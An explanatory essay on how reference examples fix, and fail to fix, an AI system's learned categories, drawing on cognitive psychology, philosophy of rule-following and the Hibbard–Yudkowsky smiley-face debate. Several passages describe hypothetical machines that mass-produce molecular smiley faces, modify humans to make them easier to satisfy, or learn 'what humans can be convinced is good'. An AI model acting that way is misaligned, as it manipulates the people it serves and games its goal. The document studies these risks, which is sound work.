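# Anchoring an AI system's learned categories to reference examples

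## What it means to anchor a category to reference cases

Many artificial intelligence (AI) systems sort things into categories. For example, a photo library groups pictures of dogs, and a content filter separates harmful messages from harmless ones. Engineers rarely write down a full rule for such a category, because nobody has one. Instead, they collect and label examples, then try to make the system's sorting agree with the labels.

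A *reference case* is an example that people choose and label to show what a category should include or leave out. *Anchoring* means using reference cases to make a system's category match the one people intend. The *intended category* is what people have in mind when they pick the cases. The *learned category* is how the system actually sorts the reference cases and any other input. The two can agree on every reference case and still differ on other inputs.

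People count a dog with three legs as a dog, and they can recognise a dog from its shadow. The ImageNet challenge, a contest whose pictures were used to train many image-recognition systems, has 1,000 categories. Mueller (2020), in *Cognitive Anthropomorphism of AI*, points out that more than 100 of them are kinds of dog and none is simply "dog". A system with those categories labels an unfamiliar dog as a particular breed, and an answer like "Chesapeake Bay Retriever" suggests a precision that the system lacks. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Alignment*, cite a worse mismatch from work by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, in which a classifier had learned to use the label "wolf" for the snow in the background of the wolf pictures. Such a system can correctly label any number of wolves in snow, even though the category it has learned is snow.

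### How a system comes to have a category

A computer receives a photograph as a grid of pixel values. A neural network turns that grid, layer by layer, into a *representation*, or *embedding*, which is a list of numbers that encodes the input. Kennington and Schlangen (2025), in *Could the Road to Grounded, Neuro-symbolic AI be Paved with Words-as-Classifiers?*, write that early layers in image networks respond to straight lines, later ones to corners, and still later ones to parts such as ears and tails. The final list can be pictured as a point in a space with many dimensions. Words have representations too, and in their space the animal words lie close together, far from the vehicle words.

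A *classifier* is a rule that takes a representation and returns a category, usually with a probability. *Training* sets the rule's adjustable numbers, called *weights*. The training program compares the classifier's output for an example with the example's label, shifts the weights to reduce the error, and repeats this over many examples.

Kennington and Schlangen's method is a clear example of anchoring. They train one small classifier per word from examples, without defining the word. When a person refers to an object as "the red box", the object's visual features become a positive example for each of the three words. Objects that nobody described with a given word serve as its negative examples. Once trained, the classifier for "red" takes the features of a new object and returns a number between 0 and 1 for how well the word fits. To find the red box in a new scene, the program multiplies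 each object's scores for the words and picks the object with the highest product.

Every training set repeats features of its source, such as the same cameras, backgrounds or type of customer. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the cases a system was trained on and the cases it later meets. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2022) illustrates this with cows. A network can find a strategy that works on its training pictures and others of the same kind, but fails on photographs of cows at home.

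### How people hold categories

The technical methods borrow, often openly, from psychologists' accounts of how people sort things. Psychologists no longer assume that a category has a definition, a list of features that all its members have and nothing else has. Gregory Murphy illustrates the problem in *Categories and Concepts*, a chapter of Noba's online psychology textbook, by trying to define "dog" as "a four-legged animal that barks." The definition fails because some dogs have lost a leg and he knew one that had lost her bark. The features that all dogs do share, such as having blood, don't distinguish them from other animals, since people have blood too.

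Experiments from the 1970s onwards found two more things that definitions do not explain. The first is *typicality*. People rate some members of a category as better examples than others, so a robin is a very typical bird and a penguin a poor example, even though both are clearly birds. Eleanor Rosch and Carolyn Mervis could predict these ratings fairly well by counting how many properties an item shared with other members of the category. The second is that some cases are unclear. McCloskey and Glucksberg asked people questions such as "Is an olive a fruit?" and "Is a sponge a kitchen utensil?", then asked again two weeks later. People changed their answers on borderline items up to 22 percent of the time.

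That figure matters for anchoring because where people contradict themselves within two weeks, the intended category has no sharp boundary for a learned category to match. Whoever adds a sponge to the reference set with a firm label is deciding where the boundary goes, and no one should treat that label as a record of what everyone already meant.

Rosch responded to the failure of definitions with *prototype theory*, which holds that people store a single summary of each category, the *prototype*. A new item counts as a member to the extent that it resembles this prototype more than it resembles others. In *Categorization and Concepts*, Goldstone, Kersten and Carvalho distinguish two versions of the theory. For someone who has seen four lizards with tails of 3, 3, 3 and 7 inches, the prototype's tail is 3 inches long if the prototype uses the most common value and 4 inches long if it uses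 the average. The theory explains why some members are more typical than others, since they are closer to the prototype, and why some cases are unclear, since they are about equally close to two prototypes.

In *exemplar theory*, which Medin and Schaffer proposed in 1978 and Nosofsky developed in the 1980s, people store individual cases, called *exemplars*, rather than a summary of each category. To classify something new, they add up its similarity to the stored members of each category, with close matches counting much more than distant ones, and choose the category with the highest total.

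Prototype and exemplar models can both explain a well-known result from Posner and Keele (1968), who trained people on distorted copies of nine-dot patterns without showing them the originals. In a later test, people classified the originals better than they classified new distortions. An exemplar model predicts this because the original is on average closer to the stored copies than a new distortion is. It also explains a finding reported by Goldstone and colleagues that the prototype model does not, which is that people do better on distortions they have seen than on new ones equally far from the original. Murphy concludes that exemplar theory has won most of the direct comparisons, but mostly in experiments where people study a few items repeatedly, and people rarely learn everyday categories such as squirrels that way. Both reviews conclude that people use more than one method. For an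 engineer, the choice depends partly on storage. A prototype takes little space, but Mueller observes that it works badly where the members differ a great deal, as chairs do, or where the average resembles no actual member.

Both theories say people classify things by similarity, but people do not always do so. Frank Keil told children and adults about a raccoon that had been dyed and surgically altered to look like a skunk. Everyone over the age of four said it was still a raccoon. Lance Rips asked people about a round object three inches across. They tended to judge it more similar to a quarter (the American coin) but more likely to be a pizza, since quarters do not come in that size. This effect is fragile, because when other researchers described the object in more detail, people's classifications followed similarity again. Still, people sometimes classify things by what they know about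 their causes or origins, and a reference case shows such knowledge only indirectly. Judging whether something counts as "harm" presumably depends more on this kind of knowledge than on similarity.

### Connected to the world, and still wrong

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) asked the related question of how the symbols in a machine could have meaning for the machine itself, when their meaning seems to come entirely from the people who interpret them. He compared this to learning Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where looking up the word for "horse" leads only to more characters, never to a horse. Harnad was criticizing symbolic AI, programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules, but *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) stresses that he thought the problem could be solved. He proposed that a neural network learn, from sensory input paired with names, the features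 that distinguish horses from things they might be confused with. Other words could then build on the grounded ones, as "zebra" builds on "horse" and "stripes". Kennington and Schlangen extend the criticism to language models trained on text, as does *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which considers the word "chair" ungrounded without any experience of chairs. Kennington and Schlangen also cite an argument by Gubelmann that language models don't need grounding.

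A grounded category can still be wrong. The wolf classifier's category is connected to the world, since it responds to real snow in real photographs, but it is the wrong category. Harnad's wording allows for this kind of error. The network learns from a "sample of confusable alternatives" and resolves the confusion only "provisionally", so a later animal may show that it picked the wrong features. If "zebra" inherits its connection to the world from "horse", it also inherits any mistakes in "horse".

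### Why shared values need shared concepts

Much of the interest in anchoring comes from AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act according to people's intentions and values. People express these using concepts, so a rule against hitting pedestrians protects only the people the system counts as pedestrians. Rane and colleagues describe an Uber self-driving car that killed a woman crossing away from a crosswalk, and they attribute her death to the system having no concept of crossing there. They argue more generally that concept alignment has to come before value alignment. Their illustration is a young child who thinks a tall, thin glass holds more juice than a short, wide one, even after watching someone pour the same amount into both. The child and an adult may both want to split the juice fairly, but they will disagree about which split is fair.

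An earlier paper, *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023), states the argument mathematically. It uses inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program observes someone's actions and infers what that person wants. Standard versions assume that the person plans with complete and correct knowledge of the situation. Suppose that Alice prefers a bakery inside a courtyard but does not realise that she can reach it through an unlocked building, so she buys her coffee at a fast-food place. The standard program concludes that she prefers fast food.

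Let $T$ stand for how the world really responds to each action, and $\tilde{T}$ for the simplified version with which the person plans. Consider one program that takes $\tilde{T}$ into account and another that assumes $T$. The difference in how well their resulting plans perform is at most

$$\frac{\gamma\,|R|^{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\cdot\max_{s,a}\lVert T(\cdot\mid s,a)-\tilde{T}(\cdot\mid s,a)\rVert_1$$

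Here $|R|^{\max}$ is the largest reward, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. The last factor is the largest mismatch between the two pictures over all situations $s$ and actions $a$. The fraction is 90 times the largest reward at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 9,900 times at $\gamma = 0.99$. This bound gives the most damage possible, and an experiment is needed to show that damage occurs.

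The study used three grid mazes with blocks, some of which had lighter squares that a walker could pass through. Some of the simulated walkers did not know about the lighter squares. In the hardest scenario, the walker preferred a pink goal but reached it in only one of the three mazes. A program that inferred only preferences concluded, confidently and wrongly, that the walker preferred the yellow goal. A program that inferred the walker's concepts and preferences together got the right answer, as did 70 percent of 100 human participants, compared with 98 or 99 percent in the easier scenarios. Across the scenarios, the joint program's answers correlated with people's at 0.970 and the simpler program's at 0.757, but correlations from only four scenarios are weak evidence. The researchers also coded the one relevant concept by hand. The study shows that an observer who misses a difference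 in concepts can infer the wrong values, but it does not show how to find that difference when nobody knows where to look.

"Prerequisite" may also be too strong a word if it means complete agreement. Rane and colleagues grant that two people can understand each other even if one thinks of an "apple" as red and sweet and the other as green and tart. With "love" or "democracy" the overlap is smaller, and people talk until they find out where they differ. An AI system needs enough overlap for the purpose, and whether it has enough must be tested.

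### Three tests of an anchor

The weakest test is *agreement on the reference cases*, which even a list of the cases and their labels passes. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) gives a small example in which the intended category is any string made of a block of zeros followed by an equally long block of ones. If the training set holds only two such strings, a list of the two can be shorter than the general rule, and a learning method that searches for the shortest fitting description may then return the list.

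Most benchmarks test for *agreement on new ordinary cases*, using examples held back from the same source as the training cases. A bare list of the training cases fails this test, but many rules other than the intended one pass. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes a toy task of telling stars from moons. A system can solve it by shape, by counting white pixels, because the moons are smaller, or by position, because stars and moons tend to appear in different parts of the image. All three rules work on new pictures from the same source, so testing on more of those pictures can't show which rule the system learned. When the researchers trained a standard network on the task, it learned to use position.

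The strongest test is therefore *agreement on unfamiliar or deliberately sought cases*. For example, the pixel-counting rule fails when the sizes of the stars and moons vary at random. The cows at home are also a test of this kind, as is any case that a person or another program has looked for because the system might get it wrong. Passing covers only the kinds of case that somebody thought to try, so there is always more to test. Someone must also supply the right answer, and which rule counts as the intended one is, as *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* puts it, "in the eye of the beholder". People readily agree that shape is the intended rule for stars and moons, but they do not readily agree on a rule for the sponge and the olive, so the test has no agreed answer to score against in that case.

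### Where an anchor can act

Engineers can use reference cases in four ways. They can set a *similarity rule* that gives each new case the label of the references it most resembles. They can use the cases in *training*, which changes the network's weights, and therefore its representations, to fit the labels. They can leave a finished model unchanged and train a *probe* on the cases, a small classifier that predicts the category from the model's internal activity. Or they can write the cases out as *precedents*, often with the reasons for each decision, and have a language model consult them when it judges a new case.

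## What a finite set of cases settles and leaves open

However engineers use their reference cases, their list is finite, and many different categories fit any finite list. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives an example. A teacher has a category of numbers in mind and answers yes to 3, 5, 13 and 19 and no to 4, 14 and 28. The category could be the odd numbers, the prime numbers from 3 to 19, or only the numbers 3, 5, 13, 19 and 62.

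Suppose the only possible inputs are the whole numbers from 1 to 100. A category assigns yes or no to each number, so there are $2^{100}$ possible categories. The teacher's seven answers leave 93 numbers open, so $2^{93}$ categories, or about $10^{28}$, agree with every answer. In general, with $N$ possible inputs and $k$ labelled cases, $2^{N-k}$ categories agree with every label. If the labels are right, one of these is the intended category. The others are *rival readings*, categories that agree with the intended one on every reference case but differ from it on at least one other input.

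Half of the categories that fit the teacher's cases contain the number 7. The same is true of every other number the teacher has not mentioned. A learner that weighted these categories equally would therefore put the chance that 7 belongs at exactly 50 percent, however many other numbers it had asked about. To do better, it has to favour some categories over others before it gets the first case. Researchers call this preference an *inductive bias*.

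### Grue, gavagai and quus

Philosophers have posed this problem in several forms that are easy to confuse. Nelson Goodman asked which categories people may project from past cases to future ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) calls an object *grue* if it is green before some chosen time $t$ and blue after it. If $t$ is next New Year's Day, every emerald that anyone has examined so far fits "grue" as well as it fits "green". Goodman answered that people have a long record of making predictions with "green" and none of making them with "grue", which is a fact about people's habits rather than about emeralds. Waiting until after New Year's Day would rule out this version of "grue", but not versions with a later $t$.

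In W. V. O. Quine's puzzle about what words refer to, a speaker of an unknown language points to a rabbit and says "gavagai", and a visiting linguist must work out whether the word means the rabbit, its ears or an animal in that position. Demichelis (2024), in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, sees the same puzzle in the classifier that used "wolf" for snow. The comparison is only partly right, because one photograph of a wolf on grass is enough to separate "wolf" from "snow". Quine also considered harder alternatives, such as "undetached rabbit part". Whenever someone points to a rabbit, they also point to an undetached rabbit part, and vice versa, so more pointing cannot separate the two meanings. Extra reference cases help rule out an alternative only if it differs from the intended category in some case people can observe. This limit also matters for probes when two properties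 coincide in every labelled example.

Saul Kripke, in his 1982 book on Wittgenstein, asked what makes one reading the correct one. In his example, a person who has never added numbers as large as 57 answers 125 to "68 + 57". A sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person has always meant *quus*, a function that gives the ordinary sum for numbers below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. The right answer would then be 5. Every sum the person has done before fits both functions. The sceptic asks which fact about the person makes it true that they meant plus. The problem is not a shortage of evidence, because the sceptic grants the person perfect memory and complete knowledge of their own mind.

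The person's disposition to give the sum when asked is an obvious candidate for what fixes the meaning of "plus". Kripke objects that nobody has a disposition to add numbers too long to read in a lifetime, so some version of quus will always fit the person's dispositions. He also objects that people are disposed to make mistakes. In the encyclopedia's example, Smith regularly forgets to carry and answers 28 to "19 + 19". If her dispositions fixed what she meant by "plus", 28 would be correct.

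This last objection applies to anchoring. A trained classifier's weights determine its output for any input, and that fixed disposition is its learned category. But the intended category concerns what the output should be, and people's labelling habits do not settle that because they include errors like Smith's. A better inductive bias can answer Goodman's question for practical purposes but not Kripke's, because somebody must already know which reading is correct to call one bias better than another.

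In *A Pragmatic Genealogy of Rule-Following*, Pettit looks for the standard for sorting cases correctly in what people do together. Examples make people sensitive to a pattern, which they then act on jointly and teach to one another. When two of them sort a case differently, they conclude that at least one of them is wrong. If Pettit is right, people never learned their categories from examples alone, because they also corrected one another.

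### What random sampling adds

Psychologists have used the *number game*, which Joshua Tenenbaum introduced in the 1990s, to study how people choose among rival readings. Participants see a few numbers from a hidden category and judge whether other numbers belong to it. *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023) lists readings that fit the single example 16, including square numbers, powers of two, even numbers, numbers ending in 6, "odds but also 16" and "97 and 16". People take the first few seriously and would not think of the last two.

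Tenenbaum modelled this with Bayes' rule. Let $h$ be a reading and $X$ the examples. Then

$$P(h \mid X) = \frac{P(X \mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'} P(X \mid h')\,P(h')}$$

The *prior* $P(h)$ is how plausible the reading was before any examples, and the *likelihood* $P(X \mid h)$ is how probable these examples would be if the reading were correct. Now suppose that the teacher draws the $n$ positive examples at random from the category, with repeats allowed. Each member of a category of size $|h|$ then has a chance of $1/|h|$ at each draw, so

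$$P(X \mid h) = \left(\frac{1}{|h|}\right)^{n}$$

for every reading that contains all the examples, and zero for the rest. This is the *size principle*. It favours small categories, and the advantage grows quickly with the number of examples.

In the number example, only 10 of the 50 odd numbers up to 100 are below 20. Four random odd numbers would all fall below 20 about once in 625 tries, so the teacher's four examples would be a strange coincidence if the category were "odd". The category "prime from 3 to 19" has only seven members, so the four examples are $(50/7)^4$, or about 2,600, times more likely under it than under "odd". A single example would be only about 7 times more likely.

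However, the likelihood alone is not enough to settle on a reading, because the smallest category that fits always has the highest likelihood. Here that category is "only these four", which would mean learning nothing beyond the list, so a prior has to count against it. The table uses invented prior weights of 1,000, 10, 1 and 0.01, which make broad, simple readings more plausible in advance. It uses the teacher's three "no" answers only to rule out readings.

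| Reading | Members up to 100 | Likelihood, compared with "odd" | Prior weight | Probability if the teacher drew the four at random from the category | Probability if the learner chose which numbers to ask about |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd | 50 | 1 | 1,000 | 7% | 99% |
| Odd from 3 to 19 | 9 | 953 | 10 | 71% | 1% |
| Prime from 3 to 19 | 7 | 2,603 | 1 | 19% | 0.1% |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | 4 | 24,414 | 0.01 | 2% | 0.001% |

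The last column follows Arbital's version of the example, in which the learner picks the numbers and the teacher only answers yes or no. All four readings predict those answers with certainty, so their sizes don't matter and their probabilities depend only on the prior. To judge whether 21 belongs, the learner adds up the probabilities of the readings that contain it. With the same seven answers and the same prior, it gets 7 percent if the teacher drew the examples at random and 99 percent if the learner picked the numbers. Changing the prior can have just as large an effect. If "odd" starts with a weight of a million instead of a thousand, its probability is 99 percent even with random draws.

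Reference sets for AI systems are rarely random samples of the intended category. The people who build them may pick clear cases because they are useful for teaching, pick hard cases because they are informative, or use whatever cases they have. If every harmful message in a reference set happens to be in English, a learner that applies the size principle will treat this as evidence that only English messages count as harmful.

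Arbital also recommends small categories, but its reason is to limit the damage when the cases are ambiguous in a way that nobody has noticed. This reason doesn't depend on how the cases were sampled. It proposes that a learner look for a category that is simple and also includes as little as possible, such as the odd numbers from 3 to 19. Suppose someone wants an AI system to make a burrito and shows it one poisoned with botulinum as a negative case. The system may rule out botulinum and still allow ricin, and a second negative case for ricin would still leave radioactive iodine. Positive cases that all happen to be safe to eat may rule out more of these poisons, if the learner stays close to them. However, such a learner also rejects real members of the category, such as 21 if the teacher meant all odd numbers.

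People seem to use the size principle some of the time. Xu and Tenenbaum (2007) applied it to Quine's problem. A child who hears a new word used for three Dalmatians has reason to think it means Dalmatians, because three dogs chosen at random would rarely all be that breed. Three experiments with adults and children supported this account over two older ones, in which learners either eliminate hypotheses by deduction or build up associations. Fernbach (2006), in *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, found that people followed the principle more often when the experiment made random sampling from the category explicit, but still not consistently.

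The prior seems to matter more than the size principle. *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bazigaran and Sohn, 2025) compares a Bayesian model's predictions with people's published answers to 255 sets of example numbers, using a score where 0 means identical. The standard model scored 0.36, and 0.30 after the researchers adjusted how strongly it preferred rules such as "multiples of 5" to ranges such as "20 to 30". A version without the size principle did about as well, at 0.33. A version without priors scored 0.66, and one that used only the most probable reading, instead of averaging over all of them, scored 0.60.

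The same study tested o1-mini, an OpenAI language model from 2024, on the game. After one example, o1-mini mostly accepted that number and nothing else. The version of the Bayesian model that best fitted its answers ignored priors and chose the category with the highest likelihood. With one example, that is the category containing only that number. The result is weak evidence about language models in general, because o1-mini is much older and smaller than today's models and answered with a direct yes or no. It does show that a learner relying on likelihood alone won't generalize beyond a single example.

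### The dispute over smiling faces

The best-known argument about reference cases in AI alignment began with a proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard. Hibbard (2001), in *Super-intelligent Machines*, wanted future machines to have love for all humans as their basic motive. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build the result into more intelligent machines as the thing they value. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, asked in a 2006 draft whether such a machine would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. Yudkowsky, in *Magical Categories*, later gave the full argument, which runs roughly as follows:

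1. The trainers label ordinary things. They mark smiles as positive, and frowns, cats, boats and cars as negative. No molecular smiley face is among them.
2. Some categories that fit all these labels include molecular smiley faces, and others exclude them.
3. The labels therefore do not determine how the machine will classify a molecular smiley face. Its inductive bias does.
4. People exclude molecular smiley faces because they do not want a galaxy full of them. This judgement depends on many of their values, and it had no effect on the labels, because the question never came up.
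5. So there is no reason to expect the machine's bias to put the boundary where people would put it.
6. A powerful machine with the goal of producing smiles may therefore count molecular smiley faces as smiles and make them in enormous numbers, since they are cheap.

Steps 2 and 3 repeat the arithmetic of the number example on a larger scale. A 256-by-256 black-and-white image has 65,536 pixels, so there are $2^{65{,}536}$ such images and $2^{2^{65{,}536}}$ ways to divide them into smiles and everything else. Step 6 also depends on the machine searching for extreme cases, which is a separate problem.

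Yudkowsky illustrates step 4, the most original part of the argument, with the case of Terri Schiavo, an American woman who was on life support after severe brain damage. A machine could learn to sort pictures of living and dead ancient Greeks without a mistake, but that would not settle whether ending her life support was murder. No ancient Greek was in her condition, so the considerations people now argue about would not have affected how anyone labeled the pictures.

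Hibbard replied on a public mailing list in June 2006. In his first message (Hibbard, 2006), he wrote that a superintelligent machine would recognise human expressions better than people do, and that tiny smiley faces would certainly not fool it. In a summary of the exchange, *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), he accused Yudkowsky of assuming that a machine could be intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a smiley face from a human face.

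Yudkowsky (2006) answered that telling two things apart is easier than classifying them as someone intends. A program can tell any two photographs apart by checking whether their pixels differ. This works for a human smile and a molecular one, and equally well for two pictures of the same smiling person. To classify them as intended, the program also needs a criterion for which differences matter. In an earlier message, Yudkowsky (2006) had written that misclassifying them looks stupid only by comparison with what the programmers wanted. I think this sufficiently answers the charge of contradiction.

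Hibbard made a better argument in his last message. He accepted that the real question was whether the machine would classify things as humans do. He pointed out that people agree about most classifications, which is how they know what others mean, and that they agree almost unanimously about what is a human. He argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine will learn to match this consensus if its training rewards agreement with humans. He granted that people disagree about some cases and that no machine could match everyone. By then he had also given up on fixing the machine's recognition of happiness in advance. From 2004 he wanted the machine to keep learning from people's agreement.

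This is convincing as a claim about ability, since a capable learner can surely learn to predict what people would call a smile. But the argument depends on rewarding "agreement with humans", and the machine has to learn that category from examples too. Yudkowsky's counterexample was a machine that counts tiny molecular speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" as people agreeing with it. Hibbard would say that no intelligent machine could make that mistake, and the two would then be having the same dispute about "agreement" that they had about "smile".

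### Whether the number of rival readings matters

About sixteen years after *Magical Categories* appeared, Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who posts as TurnTrout, argued in a comment that its argument from the number of possible categories had turned out wrong or irrelevant. He said that learners have built-in preferences that rule out nearly all of those categories, and that Yudkowsky had been too pessimistic about these preferences. Turner also asked a language model about the molecular smiley face, and it gave the answer people would give.

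Turner is right that the number of rival readings proves little. A learner that weighted them all equally would do no better than chance on new cases, and trained networks do far better than that. Yudkowsky could accept this, because he wrote that learning from labels is almost entirely a matter of inductive bias. They disagree about how well the bias of real learners matches people's intentions, and counting rival readings cannot settle that. The network that sorted stars from moons by their position had a bias that worked on new pictures from the same source, but it still learned the wrong rule.

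The language model's answer is evidence that training on human text can teach a system much of what people know about where a category ends, including cases that nobody labelled for the purpose. It is weaker evidence about unfamiliar cases, since people had been writing about molecular smiley faces online for years. Other commenters argued that a system that has learned to give answers people rate highly would say the right thing about smiley faces whatever category guided its own actions. Turner's test shows that the model can produce the human classification, but Hibbard's proposal also requires the machine to use that classification as its goal.

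### Natural abstractions

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, has proposed that different learners tend to share these preferences. His *natural abstraction hypothesis* holds that many different minds observing the same world will arrive at many of the same high-level concepts, because those concepts efficiently summarize what is useful for prediction. *A Test Suite for Concepts* illustrates the question with a human and a robot who look at a tree. The question is whether each of them treats the tree as a thing and, if they talk about it, whether they mean the same thing.

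Wentworth's mathematical version uses *natural latents*. A latent is something a mind infers without observing it directly, such as what dogs in general are like. It is natural if it meets two conditions, at least approximately. First, once a mind knows the latent, learning about one dog gives it no further information about another. Second, a mind can work out the latent from any reasonably large group of dogs. Two minds that have seen entirely different dogs can then end up with the same concept.

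If the hypothesis is true, reference cases only have to pick out one category from a short list that the teacher and the learner already share, rather than one from $2^{93}$. Categories like "grue" or "97 and 16" would not be on that list, but "snow" and "wolf" both would, so the classifier confused two natural concepts. People would still need well-chosen cases to separate ordinary concepts like these.

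The hypothesis is also better supported for some concepts than for others. *A Test Suite for Concepts* criticises Wentworth and his collaborator for repeatedly using examples such as dogs, trees, teacups and volumes of gas, and very rarely discussing "friendship", "loyalty" or "goodness", although concepts like these account for much of the interest in the subject. One reader doubted that even "chair" qualifies, since what rocking chairs, stools and aeroplane seats share is that a person can sit on them. Another pointed out that "honesty" includes a judgement that the behaviour is good, which may be why people hesitate to call a wartime ambush dishonest.

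Yudkowsky expects an AI system's concepts to resemble human ones where they serve purely to predict the natural world, and he would not be surprised to find recognisable thoughts about electrons. He expects less resemblance for concepts that concern possible actions, and much less for concepts whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. He gives the example of "easy to understand", a concept that a system may not have of its own if it experiences no effort. He thinks human values depend on human minds in the same way.

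Wentworth largely agrees that a system would not apply "easy to understand" to itself as people do. But he answers that a system that predicts people may still need the concept "easy for a human to understand", because people's behaviour depends on it. The same reasoning could apply to human values. This reply is plausible and makes the hypothesis testable for value-laden concepts, but the distinction from Turner's case still applies, because a system could use a concept to predict people without being guided by it in its own actions.

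### Explaining why people picked the cases

Charlie Steiner, who also works on alignment, has pointed out a rival reading of the examples that a learner becomes more likely to adopt as it improves. Suppose people show a system examples of good outcomes. Those examples are in the set because humans picked them, so "things that humans would pick" fits them at least as well as "good" does, and fits better wherever people made a mistake. That category also includes things that are not good, such as an advertisement that persuades people to add it to the set, or a pattern of flashing lights that makes someone press the button to select it. *Communicating concepts in value learning* raises the same worry, that labels may end up specifying "stuff that humans can be convinced is good".

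Suppose that the teacher in the number game means "prime" but wrongly answers yes to 91, which is 7 times 13. "Prime" now conflicts with that label, while "numbers that this teacher calls prime" fits them all. A crude learner might ignore the conflicting label. A better learner, one that predicts the teacher's answers more accurately, will learn the teacher's habits, including the mistakes. The same thing happens when Smith's dispositions in arithmetic are substituted for what she means.

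Steiner suggests that the system should reason about what people intend. It would treat the labels as coming from a teacher who has a category in mind, chooses cases to convey it and sometimes makes mistakes. The size principle already contains a simple model of this kind, in which the teacher draws examples at random from the category. A fuller model would also include the teacher's error rate, so that the system could treat 91 as a mistake and keep "prime". This answers part of the objection, because the system can then represent the difference between what the teacher meant and what the teacher picked.

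The labels do not show where a teacher's answers differ from what the teacher means. A teacher who means "prime" but mistakenly labels 91 as prime gives the same answers as one who means "prime, or 91" and makes no mistakes. To prefer the first explanation, the system needs assumptions about what people tend to mean and how they tend to go wrong, which the labels do not supply. Such assumptions are easy to find for primes but much harder to find for "harm", where people disagree about which judgements are mistakes. And on a question the teacher has never considered, like the one Terri Schiavo's case raised, the teacher may have no intention for the system to recover.

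Further contact with the teacher can help. A teacher who sees that 91 is 7 times 13 will withdraw the answer, which favours "prime" over "prime, or 91". Pettit describes this kind of correction, which a fixed list of cases cannot provide. But a system that acts in the world can also affect what people say. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) still rejected the argument about smiley faces, but he withdrew his proposal because he now thought that the machine would modify humans to make them easier to satisfy. People altered in this way might sincerely agree with all the machine's classifications. To learn from a teacher's change of mind, a system has to know whether the teacher noticed a mistake or gave in to pressure, and people would have to teach it that distinction with cases as well.

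## Measuring how similar a new case is to the references

Reference cases don't specify how to classify most inputs, so the learner's inductive bias determines how the system classifies them. When a system sorts by similarity, engineers can trace much of that bias to the *similarity function*, the rule that computes how alike two representations are.

### Two decision rules

The *nearest-prototype rule* summarises each category by its average. If category $A$ has $n$ reference cases with representations $a_1, \dots, a_n$, its prototype is

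$$\mu_A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i$$

The program measures how far the new case $x$ lies from each prototype, usually by adding up the squared differences in every dimension, and picks the nearest. If it also needs a probability, it converts each distance into a similarity that shrinks exponentially, then divides by the total over all categories $k$:

$$P(A\mid x) = \frac{e^{-\lVert x-\mu_A\rVert^2}}{\sum_{k} e^{-\lVert x-\mu_k\rVert^2}}$$

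Jake Snell and colleagues used this rule in 2017 in *prototypical networks*, which also train the representation to suit it.

Robert Nosofsky's *exemplar rule*, from 1986, keeps every reference case. The program first measures the distance from the new case to each reference case $y$. In the simplest version, it multiplies the difference in each dimension $j$ by a weight $w_j$ and adds up the results:

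$$d(x,y) = \sum_j w_j\,\lvert x_j - y_j\rvert$$

This is called *city-block distance*, because it adds up like a walk along a grid of streets. The weights are never negative and sum to 1. The program then turns each distance into a similarity, $e^{-c\,d(x,y)}$, where $c$ sets how fast similarity falls off. With $c = 5$, a reference case at distance 0.2 has a similarity of 0.37, and one at distance 0.6 has only 0.05. Finally, the program divides the summed similarity to $A$'s exemplars by the summed similarity to all exemplars:

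$$P(A\mid x) = \frac{\sum_{a\in A} e^{-c\,d(x,a)}}{\sum_{\text{all } y} e^{-c\,d(x,y)}}$$

The same rule works with very different distance measures. *Compositional diversity in visual concept learning* (2023) applies it to drawings of alien figures using two of them. One compares features from an image network, and the other counts the edits needed to turn a coded description of one figure's parts into the description of another's.

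The two rules can disagree badly when a category has more than one cluster. Suppose an alarm learns "dangerous room temperature" from reference cases at 2, 4, 36 and 38 °C, and "safe" from cases at 19, 21 and 23 °C. The dangerous cases average 20 °C and the safe ones 21 °C, so the nearest-prototype rule calls 20 °C dangerous and 38 °C safe. The exemplar rule gets both right, since 20 °C is one degree from two safe cases and 16 degrees from the closest dangerous ones, while 38 °C is itself a dangerous reference case. An engineer could fix the prototype rule by giving "dangerous" a cold prototype and a hot one, but would first have to notice the two clusters.

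### The same references with different weights

Suppose a program has two reference mushrooms, an edible one at (0, 0) and a poisonous one at (1, 1). The first number describes the shape of the cap and the second its colour. A new mushroom at (0.2, 0.9) is shaped much like the edible one and coloured much like the poisonous one. The table shows the exemplar rule applied with $c = 5$.

| Weights (shape, colour) | Distance to edible | Distance to poisonous | Similarity to edible | Similarity to poisonous | Probability of edible |
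|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.2 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.183 | 0.037 | 83% |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.064 | 0.105 | 38% |
| 0.2, 0.8 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.022 | 0.301 | 7% |

In the first row, for example, the distance to the edible mushroom is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.34. The reference cases, their labels and the new mushroom are the same in every row. Only the weights change, so they determine whether the program classifies the new mushroom as edible.

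The probability also depends on $c$ and on the number of reference cases. With the weights in the first row, it falls from 83 to 58 percent when $c$ drops to 1 and rises to 99.8 percent when $c$ increases to 20. The number of reference cases matters because the rule adds up similarities. If somebody enters the edible mushroom ten times by mistake, the 7 percent in the last row becomes 43 percent, even though the duplicates add no new information.

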